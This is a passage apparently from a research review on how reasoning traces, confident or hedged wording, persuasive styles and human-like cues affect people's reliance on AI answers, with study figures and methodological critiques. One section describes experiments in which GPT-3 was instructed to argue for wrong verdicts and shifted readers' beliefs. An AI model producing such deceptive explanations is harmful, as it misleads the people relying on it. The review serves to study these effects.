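The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large. People seem to have considered the reason more carefully when agreeing was more inconvenient. If AI explanations work in the same way, an empty one should be most persuasive when little is at stake.

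In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software that recommended food. They assigned 30 people to see no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and found similar levels of trust with the empty and real explanations. They say only that empty explanations "may" produce similar trust, and a study this small could easily miss a difference. If there were ten people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 0.9 standard deviations either way.

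Other experiments suggest that people don't accept just any explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations of the AI's prediction, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had reached it. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who saw no explanation. Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, and that even meaningful ones couldn't make people trust an inaccurate system. People's stated trust also differed from how they behaved, which is a reason to be cautious about the food study's trust ratings.

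Fernandes and colleagues suggest that full traces acted like placebic explanations for the 35% of readers who mainly accepted the AI's answers. Their study couldn't test this because it had no group that saw an empty or irrelevant trace. Palod and colleagues' experiment hinted at the opposite, because traces seemed to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which an empty text couldn't do.

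### Did enjoyment cause overestimation?

The most direct attempt to connect fluency with reasoning text is a mediation analysis in the 559-person trial. Mediation analysis estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. Fernandes and colleagues used it to test whether reasoning text led people to overestimate their scores by making them trust the AI more or enjoy the chat more.

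Both traces and summaries raised trust and enjoyment. In an analysis that included both ratings, only enjoyment had a statistically significant indirect effect on overestimation. This effect was about 0.067 standard deviations for full traces (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.129) and almost the same for summaries.

The 0.067 is the product of two estimates. Full traces raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations, and each extra standard deviation of enjoyment was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. One standard deviation of overestimation is about two problems out of ten, so the results convert to problems roughly as follows.

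| Extra overestimation, compared with answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Through enjoyment | 0.14 problems | 0.14 problems |
| Through trust | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Through neither | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Even if the analysis is right, enjoyment accounts for only about a fifth of the full-trace group's extra overestimation. Most of the rest probably reflects that group's lower scores. For summaries, the paper reports that trust and enjoyment fully explain the effect, but the total difference of 0.22 problems wasn't statistically significant, so there may have been no effect.

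Fernandes and colleagues interpret the result as support for processing fluency. But the enjoyment scale covered interest, excitement and novelty, not ease. The same questionnaire had a scale for clarity, efficiency and ease of use, which sounds much closer to fluency, but the researchers left it out of the mediation analysis. On that scale, which runs from −3 to +3, summaries scored 0.94 and answers alone 0.89, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Full traces scored somewhat higher, at 1.07.

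Enjoyment was also the same with summaries as with full traces, although summaries should be easier to read. The enjoyment ratings may therefore have reflected something other than ease of reading, such as the novelty of watching an AI work through a problem.

The link between enjoyment and overestimation may not be causal either. The researchers randomly assigned whether people saw reasoning text, but not how much they enjoyed the chat. People rated their enjoyment after finishing all ten problems, so feeling that they had done well may have made them enjoy the chat more. Some people may also give high ratings to everything. That could explain why people in the same trial who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more carefully also overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.18), since careful thinking seems unlikely to make people overconfident.

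It is also hard to separate enjoyment from trust, because the two ratings had a correlation of 0.65. When the researchers analysed trust without enjoyment, it also had a significant indirect effect, of 0.047 standard deviations for full traces. When they included both, the estimates linking them to overestimation were 0.15 for enjoyment and 0.09 for trust. Only the enjoyment estimate was significant, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it is little more than half its standard error.

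Another problem is that overestimation depends on people's actual scores as well as their guesses. Enjoyment could plausibly raise the guesses, but they were about the same in all three groups. Analyzing the guesses alone would have been a clearer test.

The mediation analysis is consistent with fluency causing overestimation, but its results would look much the same if fluency had no effect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate fluency's effect from other influences, and they suggest an experiment that varies fluency while keeping length fixed.

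### Feeling informed about a chart

A more recent study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), found that explanations made people feel they understood more, but it didn't test whether they actually understood more. The 128 participants saw seven charts of the kind specialists use to explain a model's predictions. The examples included a patient's risk of dying, demand for rental bikes and a faulty circuit board. Participants rated each chart twice, once on its own and once beside an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol.

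The written explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. In a mediation analysis, perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. The researchers acknowledge that people may have understood the charts better or only felt that they did.

In the circuit board example, the chart was a photograph with the suspicious area in yellow. The explanation said that the colours showed where the model had found a problem, not why, yet perceived understanding rose more than in any other example, by 0.53 points. People had learned how to read the picture, and some may have mistaken that for knowing how the model works. Their answers could also be reasonable, because "how the model works" is a vague phrase that can include what the colours mean.

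Fluency may not have caused the rise in trust. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention accuracy improvements where it could, and its text for the circuit board included a reported rise in inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% with similar pictures. A reader who trusts a system more after learning this is responding to evidence, even if the text is also fluent.

People spent about 5% longer on the pages with explanations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). They may have skimmed the extra text, or it may have saved them time working out the chart. A short comprehension test would have helped distinguish these possibilities. Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance for high-stakes uses.

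### Does harder text make people think harder?

If easy text makes people complacent, harder text might make them more careful. Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues reported this effect in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the students had to find the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Students who read the problems in small, pale grey italics solved 2.45 of them on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in ordinary black type.

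Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, with 7,367 people in total. People solved an average of 1.43 problems with ordinary type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved with hard-to-read type to 0.05 more, so any benefit is at most about a tenth of the 0.55-problem improvement in the original study. Only the original experiment found a significant improvement.

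The original result probably came from an unusually weak control group. The whole difference was in one problem, about machines making widgets. It was solved by 16 of the 20 students who read it in hard-to-read type and 4 of the 20 in the control group, who read it in ordinary type. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If the control group had done as well, the experiment wouldn't have found a significant effect.

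Defenders of the original finding suggested that hard-to-read type helps only people with enough ability to benefit from extra thought. But Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among Yale students, people with high scores on a reasoning test, or people who could solve all three problems once they were told that the tempting answers were wrong.

People did find the harder type more difficult to read. In the largest experiment, they rated its difficulty at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for ordinary type. In the four experiments that measured time, people took 53 seconds with the harder type and 50 with ordinary type. But an earlier replication found no sign that harder type made people less confident in their answers. This is hard to reconcile with the fluency account, since people noticed the difficulty without concluding that the problems were harder or their answers less certain.

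Meyer and colleagues thought that hard-to-read type might still help memory, because several research groups had found that it did, though others hadn't. *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* disputes this benefit too. Some difficulties do help people learn, such as waiting longer before studying something again, but making text harder to read doesn't seem to.

The 2007 result still influences advice about AI. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) criticised a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommended harder-to-read type for an AI transcription tool so that people would catch more errors, and traced that advice to the Princeton experiment. The failed replications remove the main support for the advice, but they don't prove it wrong, because finding a typing error is a different task from solving a puzzle.

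### Should reasoning text be less fluent?

Fernandes and colleagues recommend that designers make reasoning text seem less fluent, for instance by removing rhetorical features and cues that suggest human-like thought. The font experiments found that less legible type doesn't improve reasoning, but they don't directly contradict this recommendation, because wording may work differently from type. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) argue that fluency has more effect when its source matches what people are judging. Ease of understanding would then affect judgments of truth more than judgments of beauty, and ease of seeing would do the reverse. Making an argument's wording less smooth might therefore affect whether people believe it.

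The proposal could mean cutting persuasive phrases that add no evidence, which may leave the text just as easy to check, or easier. It could also mean making sentences clumsier or steps harder to follow, which would probably discourage checking. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations that took more work to check didn't seem to reduce overreliance.

Less fluent text might also lower people's confidence without helping them judge an answer. Suppose plainer wording had made everyone in the trial's summary group 22 percentage points less confident on every problem. Their average confidence would have matched their 61% accuracy, eliminating their overconfidence on average. But they would still have been about 6 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Their average Brier score would have improved from 0.296 to 0.247, close to the 0.25 they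 would have scored by reporting 50% confidence every time.

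## Do persuasive and confident wording change how far people rely on an answer?

How confident an AI sounds affects how often people accept its answer, but openly persuasive writing doesn't seem to. In one experiment, people accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a confident sentence and 84% when it ended with a hesitant one. In another, people were no more likely to agree when explanations were written as propaganda than when they were neutral. If designers want to remove rhetorical features from reasoning text, as Fernandes and colleagues recommend, unjustified confidence is probably a better target than flowery language.

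### Persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people one of two prediction tasks. Half judged from a short profile whether a high school student would pass a class, and the other half whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. Each person made 20 decisions with help from GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time, and found out after each decision whether they had been right.

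The study had four groups of 80 people. One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write the explanations plainly, in "a persuasive style" or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style", and all were similar in length. For a 28-year-old manager, the plain version listed her job, education and investment gains. The propaganda version described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

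The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not detectably change (p = 0.44). Only people who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than the group shown only its predictions (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations was not significant, and reliance declined with propaganda-style explanations.

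Reliance seems to have depended on whether people got an explanation at all, not on how persuasive its wording was. The effect did not grow from the neutral explanations to the propaganda, as it should have if persuasive wording drove reliance. Similarly, in the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, any reasoning raised agreement, and extra arguments added almost nothing.

Marusich and colleagues suggest that people didn't find the propaganda convincing. The people who read it also took the longest to decide, even though the timer started only after the whole explanation had appeared. But they report no significant differences among the three explanation types, so the propaganda may have worked as well as the neutral text. Subtler persuasion might also work better than text full of deliberate fallacies, especially on people who don't immediately learn whether the AI was right.

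The AI's predictions were usually right, so it is also unclear why following them more often didn't make people more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy stays the same only if the acceptance rate for wrong predictions rises about 2.3 times as much as the rate for right ones (0.7 / 0.3).

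The explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the evidence is weak. If people had accepted both kinds of prediction 5 percentage points more often, accuracy would have improved by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), and an experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss that. Fewer people beat GPT-4o's accuracy with the two persuasive styles (37 of 160) than with neutral explanations or none (49 of 160), but that evidence is weak too.

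### A single confident sentence

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, 68 people each saw six answers to factual questions, three with sound reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. The reasoning ended with a confident sentence (such as "I am confident in my reasoning"), a hesitant one or neither.

| Final sentence | Accepted the answer | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | Trust in the information (1 to 5) |
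|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 96% | 5.96 | 4.14 |
| None | 91% | 5.59 | 3.97 |
| Hesitant | 84% | 5.31 | 3.75 |

The 12-point difference in acceptance has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19 points, assuming the decisions are independent. One sentence can therefore noticeably change acceptance when the rest of the text stays the same.

Sun and colleagues warn that confident wording could make people trust weak reasoning too much. But their experiment probably contained no wrong answers. They describe changing the reasoning for each question, not the answer, which suggests that, as in the Miami example, the other answers were right even when the reasoning was flawed.

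If so, the best strategy was to accept every answer, and the hesitant sentence and the flawed reasoning both only led people to reject more right answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether confident wording causes overreliance.

The researchers also varied when people saw the reasoning. Acceptance was 89% when it appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when people had to press a "Show/Hide thinking steps" button to see it. The differences weren't significant. The comparison is useful because the button is similar to ChatGPT's drop-down, which the 559-person trial left out. But each version had only 22 or 23 people, and the interval for the difference between the delayed and on-demand versions runs from about −2 to +16 points, so timing could matter as much as the final sentence did. The researchers also don't report how many people in the on-demand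 group opened the reasoning.

Wording had a much larger effect in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little. The gap between the extremes is far too large to be due to chance. The final sentence may have mattered less in Sun's experiment because people also had an explanation to judge, and some would have known that Miami is in Florida.

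### Does a confident tone hide mistakes?

People might check reasoning less carefully when it sounds confident. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park and colleagues showed each of 800 people one everyday situation, with a picture, a description, an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The researchers had GPT-4 add words such as "might" or "definitely" to make hedged and confident versions of nearly identical length.

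Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. The table shows the share who said yes, as reported in the November 2025 version of the paper. A verdict counts as right if it matches the majority judgment of human annotators.

| Tone | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% |

People reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, but they didn't agree with the AI more. When the verdict was right, their average agreement was 4.97 out of 7 with a confident tone and 5.11 with a neutral one. Trust also barely changed. The paper's conclusion that a confident tone inflates reliance therefore goes beyond its results.

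It is also unclear whether people became worse at finding errors or just less willing to report them. The percentages in the table appear to include responses to sound reasoning, where reporting an error is a false alarm. For right verdicts, they average about 35%, which matches the average for all four kinds of reasoning, while the three flawed kinds alone average 46%. If a confident tone reduced false alarms as much as correct reports, people could still tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning as well as before. However, the paper reports that detection fell for every type of planted error, by up to 10 points, so fewer false alarms can't explain the whole drop.

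A later revision of the paper gives overall figures of 40.5% for confident wording, 47.0% for neutral and 50.4% for hedged. If each tone had about 267 participants, each difference has a margin of error of roughly ±8 percentage points. The difference between confident and hedged wording is fairly reliable, but neither differs clearly from neutral wording.

Whether people noticed an error depended more on the kind of error than on the tone. When the verdict was right, 31% of people noticed a missing step, 55% a contradiction and 51% an invented detail. When the reasoning was sound, people still reported an error in 4% of cases where the verdict was right and 27% where it was wrong. Some people seem to have decided that the reasoning was bad because they disliked the verdict.

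### Saying "I'm not sure"

An earlier experiment suggests that hedging can help people avoid mistakes. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

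| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often and gave significantly more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. According to an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't significant.

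Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but the case for saying "I" is weak. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, and within each group, impersonal hedges seemed to have the larger effect. People agreed with 70.9% of answers that had an impersonal hedge and 84.7% of those without one. For first-person hedges, the figures were 73.4% and 79.5%, a difference that wasn't significant.

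First-person hedges made people less keen to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges), which may discourage companies from adding them. The hedges didn't make the AI seem more human.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were as likely to be right as the others. Hedging seems to have helped by prompting people to check. People in the first-person group searched the web on 34% of questions with hedged answers and 23% of the others. People without the AI got 74% of the questions right, mostly by searching, so someone who ignored the AI and searched instead would raise their chance of being right from 50% to about 74%.

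The same hedge could do harm if the AI were more accurate. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, replacing its answer with a search would lower the chance of being right to 74%. Random hedges would also be less useful where people cannot check the answer.

### Explanations for wrong answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that argued for the wrong conclusion. They asked 589 people to rate 20 statements from news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw an explanation from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the verdict whether or not it was right.

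In Danry and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The explanations made people's beliefs less accurate, but the verdict accounted for most of the change.

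The researchers also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading them (by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones). But this may be because people's first ratings left more room to change in the wrong direction than in the right one. Someone who first rates a false headline at 2 can lower the rating by only one point after a correct explanation, but can raise it by three after a wrong one. The two kinds of explanation didn't differ measurably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so there is little reason to think the deceptive ones were written more persuasively.

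People paid some attention to the argument, since belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict. But participants who did well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem weren't detectably better at resisting wrong verdicts, and people who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

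The preprint also covers about 600 people who rated trivia, but its published trivia example is mislabeled. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The main results, those in the 2025 paper, don't depend on this example.

These explanations often contained new claims, so the experiment is better evidence about misleading content than about confident wording. One explanation supported a false headline about Planned Parenthood by describing a nationwide bus tour. Even a reader who ignored the tone could reasonably have treated that detail as evidence.

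### When is a statement of confidence useful?

Confident or hesitant wording is informative only if it tracks how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and uses hesitant wording for half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. A hesitant answer then has a 44% chance of being right (0.08 / 0.18), and a confident one has an 88% chance (0.72 / 0.82). If the AI hedged at random, both would have an 80% chance.

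The benefit also depends on how strongly people respond. Let $A_c$ and $A_h$ be the shares of confident and hesitant answers that people accept, and let $h_w$ and $h_r$ be the shares of wrong and right answers that the AI words hesitantly. If people go only by the wording, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones is

$$(A_c - A_h)(h_w - h_r)$$

In the example, $h_w - h_r$ is 0.4. With the acceptance rates from Sun's experiment (96% and 84%), people would accept right answers only about 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With the most extreme phrases in the table from *Relying on the Unreliable* (96% and 4%), the difference would be about 37 points. If the AI hedged at random, the difference would be zero, however strongly people responded to hedging.

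This calculation leaves out the benefit Kim and colleagues found when a hedge leads people to check another source. But it fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's own confidence.

An AI also has to hedge often enough to flag its mistakes. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Park and colleagues examined how six older models, including GPT-4o, reasoned about moral situations. Words expressing certainty appeared in 23% to 36% of the outputs, and hedges in only 4% to 9%. If a model is wrong 20% of the time but hedges only 9% of its answers, it can flag at most 45% of its mistakes, even if it never hedges a right answer.

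## Do human-like cues change how far people rely on an answer?

Human-like cues can make an AI seem warmer and more human, but experiments have found little sign that they make people rely on it more. Most of these experiments varied a chatbot's manner or the way researchers introduced it, not the wording of its reasoning. Nobody appears to have tested whether removing words like "hmm" and "wait" from a reasoning trace, while keeping all its steps, changes how far people rely on the answer.

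### Which cues appear in reasoning text?

An anthropomorphic cue is a feature that makes a system seem human. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, sort these cues into four kinds: perceptual (such as a face), linguistic (such as "I" or "please"), behavioural (such as adapting to the user) and cognitive (such as self-correction or expressed uncertainty). Reasoning text can contain linguistic and cognitive cues, and the display around it can add others.

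| Cue | Example | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|
| First-person thought verbs | "I think", "I believe" | Partly, in hedges |
| Pauses | A delay before the answer | Partly, with too few people to settle it |
| Self-corrections and interjections | "wait", "hmm", "aha" | Apparently not |
| Statements of intention | "I aim to be supportive" | Only together with a pause |
| Warmth | "Great question", emojis | Yes, but in answers |
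| Labels and icons | "Thinking", a picture of a brain | Apparently only with other cues |

The closest test of first-person wording is the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" had similar effects on agreement. The closest test of pauses is the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which a short delay before the reasoning had no clear effect on acceptance.

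The effect of labels is harder to assess. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Göldi and Rietsche in which a chatbot displayed a brain icon with statements such as "I believe that the user stated...". People felt more strongly that the system had behaved as they expected. The icon and the statements appeared together, so either could have caused the effect.

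Human-like cues also don't always appear together. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, wrote prompts that produced 690 questions about who was in the wrong in an everyday conflict, and counted the cues in four models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used first-person words in 84% of its answers and GPT-4.1 Mini in only 12%. Yet GPT-4.1 Mini's answers scored highest for warmth and human-like style. A text may therefore still sound quite human after its first-person words are removed. The study covered answers, not reasoning traces, and didn't test how readers responded.

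### Five seconds of "thinking"

Cox and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on "thinking" displays. They asked 234 people in the United States to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and, separately, a situation that had upset them. The chatbot gave short advice on each. Before each reply, one group saw a panel with a supportive thought for five seconds, another saw an expert-sounding thought, and a third saw no thought.

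| Average rating | Supportive thought | Expert-sounding thought | No thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Empathy (0 to 100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

The chatbot seemed significantly warmer and more empathetic with a supportive thought than with no thought. Its warmth rating was 0.7 points higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 1.1). The expert-sounding thought significantly raised scores on the understanding and trust scale, which combines trust with the feeling that the chatbot understood one's goals and needs.

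Competence ratings were higher for the expert-sounding chatbot, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.14). The ratings weren't precise enough to rule out a modest effect. The paper's description of this chatbot as seeming competent comes from participants' written comments.

Each of these "thoughts" was a sentence or two about the chatbot's values, such as aiming to give "expert guidance" based on evidence. GPT-4o wrote them from a separate instruction to describe what the chatbot aimed to uphold, not what it would advise. They had little in common with a reasoning trace, and a reader couldn't have used them to check the chatbot's advice.

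The group that saw no thoughts also didn't have the five-second pause while a panel was shown, so the pause may explain some of the differences. Several participants mentioned the pause, and one said that when the chatbot paused to think, "it made the conversation feel more real and human". The two groups that saw thoughts waited equally long, and the only significant difference reported between them was how emotionally responsive the chatbot seemed (49 out of 100 with the supportive thought, 39 with the expert-sounding one). The wording probably affected whether the chatbot seemed caring, but the gain in trust could have come from the wait.

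An earlier experiment by Schmidmaier and colleagues, which Cox and colleagues also describe, offers some evidence that wording has an effect. People found the chatbot more empathetic when it showed short reflections such as "That makes me sad" instead of the usual typing indicator. A typing indicator also fills the wait, so the pause is a less likely explanation for this result.

A few people found the displays of supportive thought patronising or fake, and others said the "thinking" had led them to expect better advice than they got. If impressive reasoning text also raises expectations, it could make a weak answer look worse.

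The experiment can't show whether any of this affects reliance. Some participants said the thoughts made them more willing to follow the advice, but the researchers didn't record whether they followed it. Advice about guilt or bedtimes also can't be checked against a correct answer, so the researchers couldn't tell appropriate reliance from overreliance.

### Friendly and tailored assistants

*Personalized to Persuade* measured decisions as well as impressions. Its 407 UK participants read about a fictional city that wanted to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both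 questions again.

The assistant gave everyone the same counterarguments, but in four styles. The plain version had no added cues. The warm version praised the user's questions and added emojis. The tailored version explained the arguments through the user's job, studies or hobbies. The fourth version was both warm and tailored.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive, lowering people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made this drop about 7 points smaller. With both, the drop was 3.6 points smaller than with the plain assistant, but this difference wasn't significant. The researchers suggest that personal references fit a warm tone but clash with a neutral one, though they didn't test this explanation.

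The two 7-point effects are tentative. Their p-values were about 0.03, and the study was only large enough to reliably detect effects about a third bigger. Neither effect remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. That adjustment may have removed part of a real effect, since warmth and tailoring changed both.

Among people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between the assistant's four styles. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. No group decided twice without an assistant, so some of the switching may have happened anyway, but the imbalance suggests that the assistant had a large influence, even when it gave only a plain list of arguments.

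The researchers designed the decision to have no correct answer, so switching shows that people followed the AI over the experts, but not that they were wrong to. Participants also had nothing to lose by choosing badly, and people with money or health at stake might respond differently to a friendly tone.

### Does an AI that seems more human get more trust?

A common worry is that human-like cues lead people to credit the AI with a mind and then rely on it too much. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested both steps. They showed people either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and did not change the AI's text.

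In the first experiment, 470 people rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, and for emotional ones, but not for physical ones, such as feeling tired. But people who saw the companion video trusted the models' outputs less than people who saw the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77 out of 7).

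The second experiment tested reliance with 604 new participants. They answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional AI from Kim and colleagues' study of sources and explanations. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with a self-contradictory explanation.

| Video | Gave the same answer as Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
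| Machines | 75.1% |
| Tools | 74.4% |
| Companions | 76.6% |

The differences were not significant. Each group answered about 1,200 questions, enough to detect a difference of roughly 5 percentage points if every answer were independent. The companion video is therefore unlikely to have a large effect, at least on low-stakes factual questions, but it could have a small one.

The machine video did make people more wary of contradictions. When Theta's explanation contradicted itself, people who had seen that video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. The researchers suggest that thinking of AI as a machine helps people stay vigilant. But half of the contradictory answers were right, so rejecting more of them wouldn't in itself have raised accuracy. This wariness would be more useful outside the experiment if contradictions there were a better sign of a wrong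 answer.

A larger study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), varied how human-like the chatbot itself was. In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a human emoji and a name, wrote informally, varied its reply speed, expressed empathy and asked follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a factual tone.

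People rated the first version 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but no more competent or intelligent. They then chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game with real rewards, and the two groups entrusted almost exactly the same amount. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends only about 0.11 standard deviations either way. This is unusually good evidence that these human-like cues had little or no average effect on trust, although entrusting points to a chatbot is different from accepting its answer to a question.

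People did send more messages to the human-like version. In an earlier survey by the same team, 76% of participants said they would prefer a more human-like AI than the one they had just used. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to add human-like cues even if the cues don't increase trust.

The average could hide differences between countries. Human-like design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, and one version lowered it in Japan. But each version had only about 100 people per country, and the researchers compared many outcomes, so these results need further study.

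*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that tested every combination of three human-like cues. The cues changed how human the AI seemed but didn't directly change trust. The researchers argue that any effect on trust comes largely through perceived human-likeness. That is possible, but perceived human-likeness was a rating, and people who already trust an AI may be more inclined to rate it as human.

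### Should designers remove human-like cues?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers and companies should stop describing intermediate text as "thinking" or "reasoning", and that deliberately making it look more human is dangerous. In their account, models produce phrases that people use when solving problems because they train on large amounts of human writing. A person's understanding has usually just changed when they say "aha", but when a model writes it, the only change is that its text is one token longer. They warn that readers who look at only parts of a long intermediate text may see familiar phrases, assume that the argument is sound, and so believe a wrong answer.

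The point about "aha" is a good reason not to treat the word as evidence of insight. Such words could still matter, because writing "wait" could lead the model to check a step. Whether a trace reflects what determined the answer is a separate question from whether its wording misleads readers.

The evidence that human-like phrases lead people to false beliefs is weak. Kambhampati and colleagues cite an experiment by Palod and colleagues in which people accepted almost the same share of wrong answers with a reasoning trace as without one, yet they cite it as showing that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers. The experiment also didn't test traces without the human-like phrases, so it couldn't have shown what effect those phrases have.

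Another study they cite suggests that such phrases alone don't make a trace appealing. Users rated DeepSeek R1's long, meandering traces the least interpretable and comprehensible of the kinds compared. These traces could still affect belief, since people may find a text hard to follow but assume that so much work must have produced a good answer.

Fernandes and colleagues similarly recommend removing cues that suggest human-like thought. This is a reasonable guess, but their trial couldn't isolate the effect of those cues because it compared whole traces and summaries against no reasoning text.

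Xiao and colleagues take the opposite view of human-like cues in general, arguing that research has concentrated too much on risk and that designers should adjust the cues to suit the task, the audience and what the system can do. Familiar language can make a system easier to use, for example in teaching or health care. They also warn that a system can disappoint or unsettle people if it seems more human than its abilities justify. This fits the complaints in Cox and colleagues' experiment about thin advice after impressive "thinking".

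Their paper is a framework, not an experiment, and the evidence for its optimistic side is limited too. Cues made chatbots seem warmer and kept people talking, but nobody has shown that they help people decide when an answer is right. The crossover in *Personalized to Persuade* might support the idea that cues work best when they match each other, but the matched version was no more persuasive than plain text. Persuading users more also doesn't necessarily benefit them.

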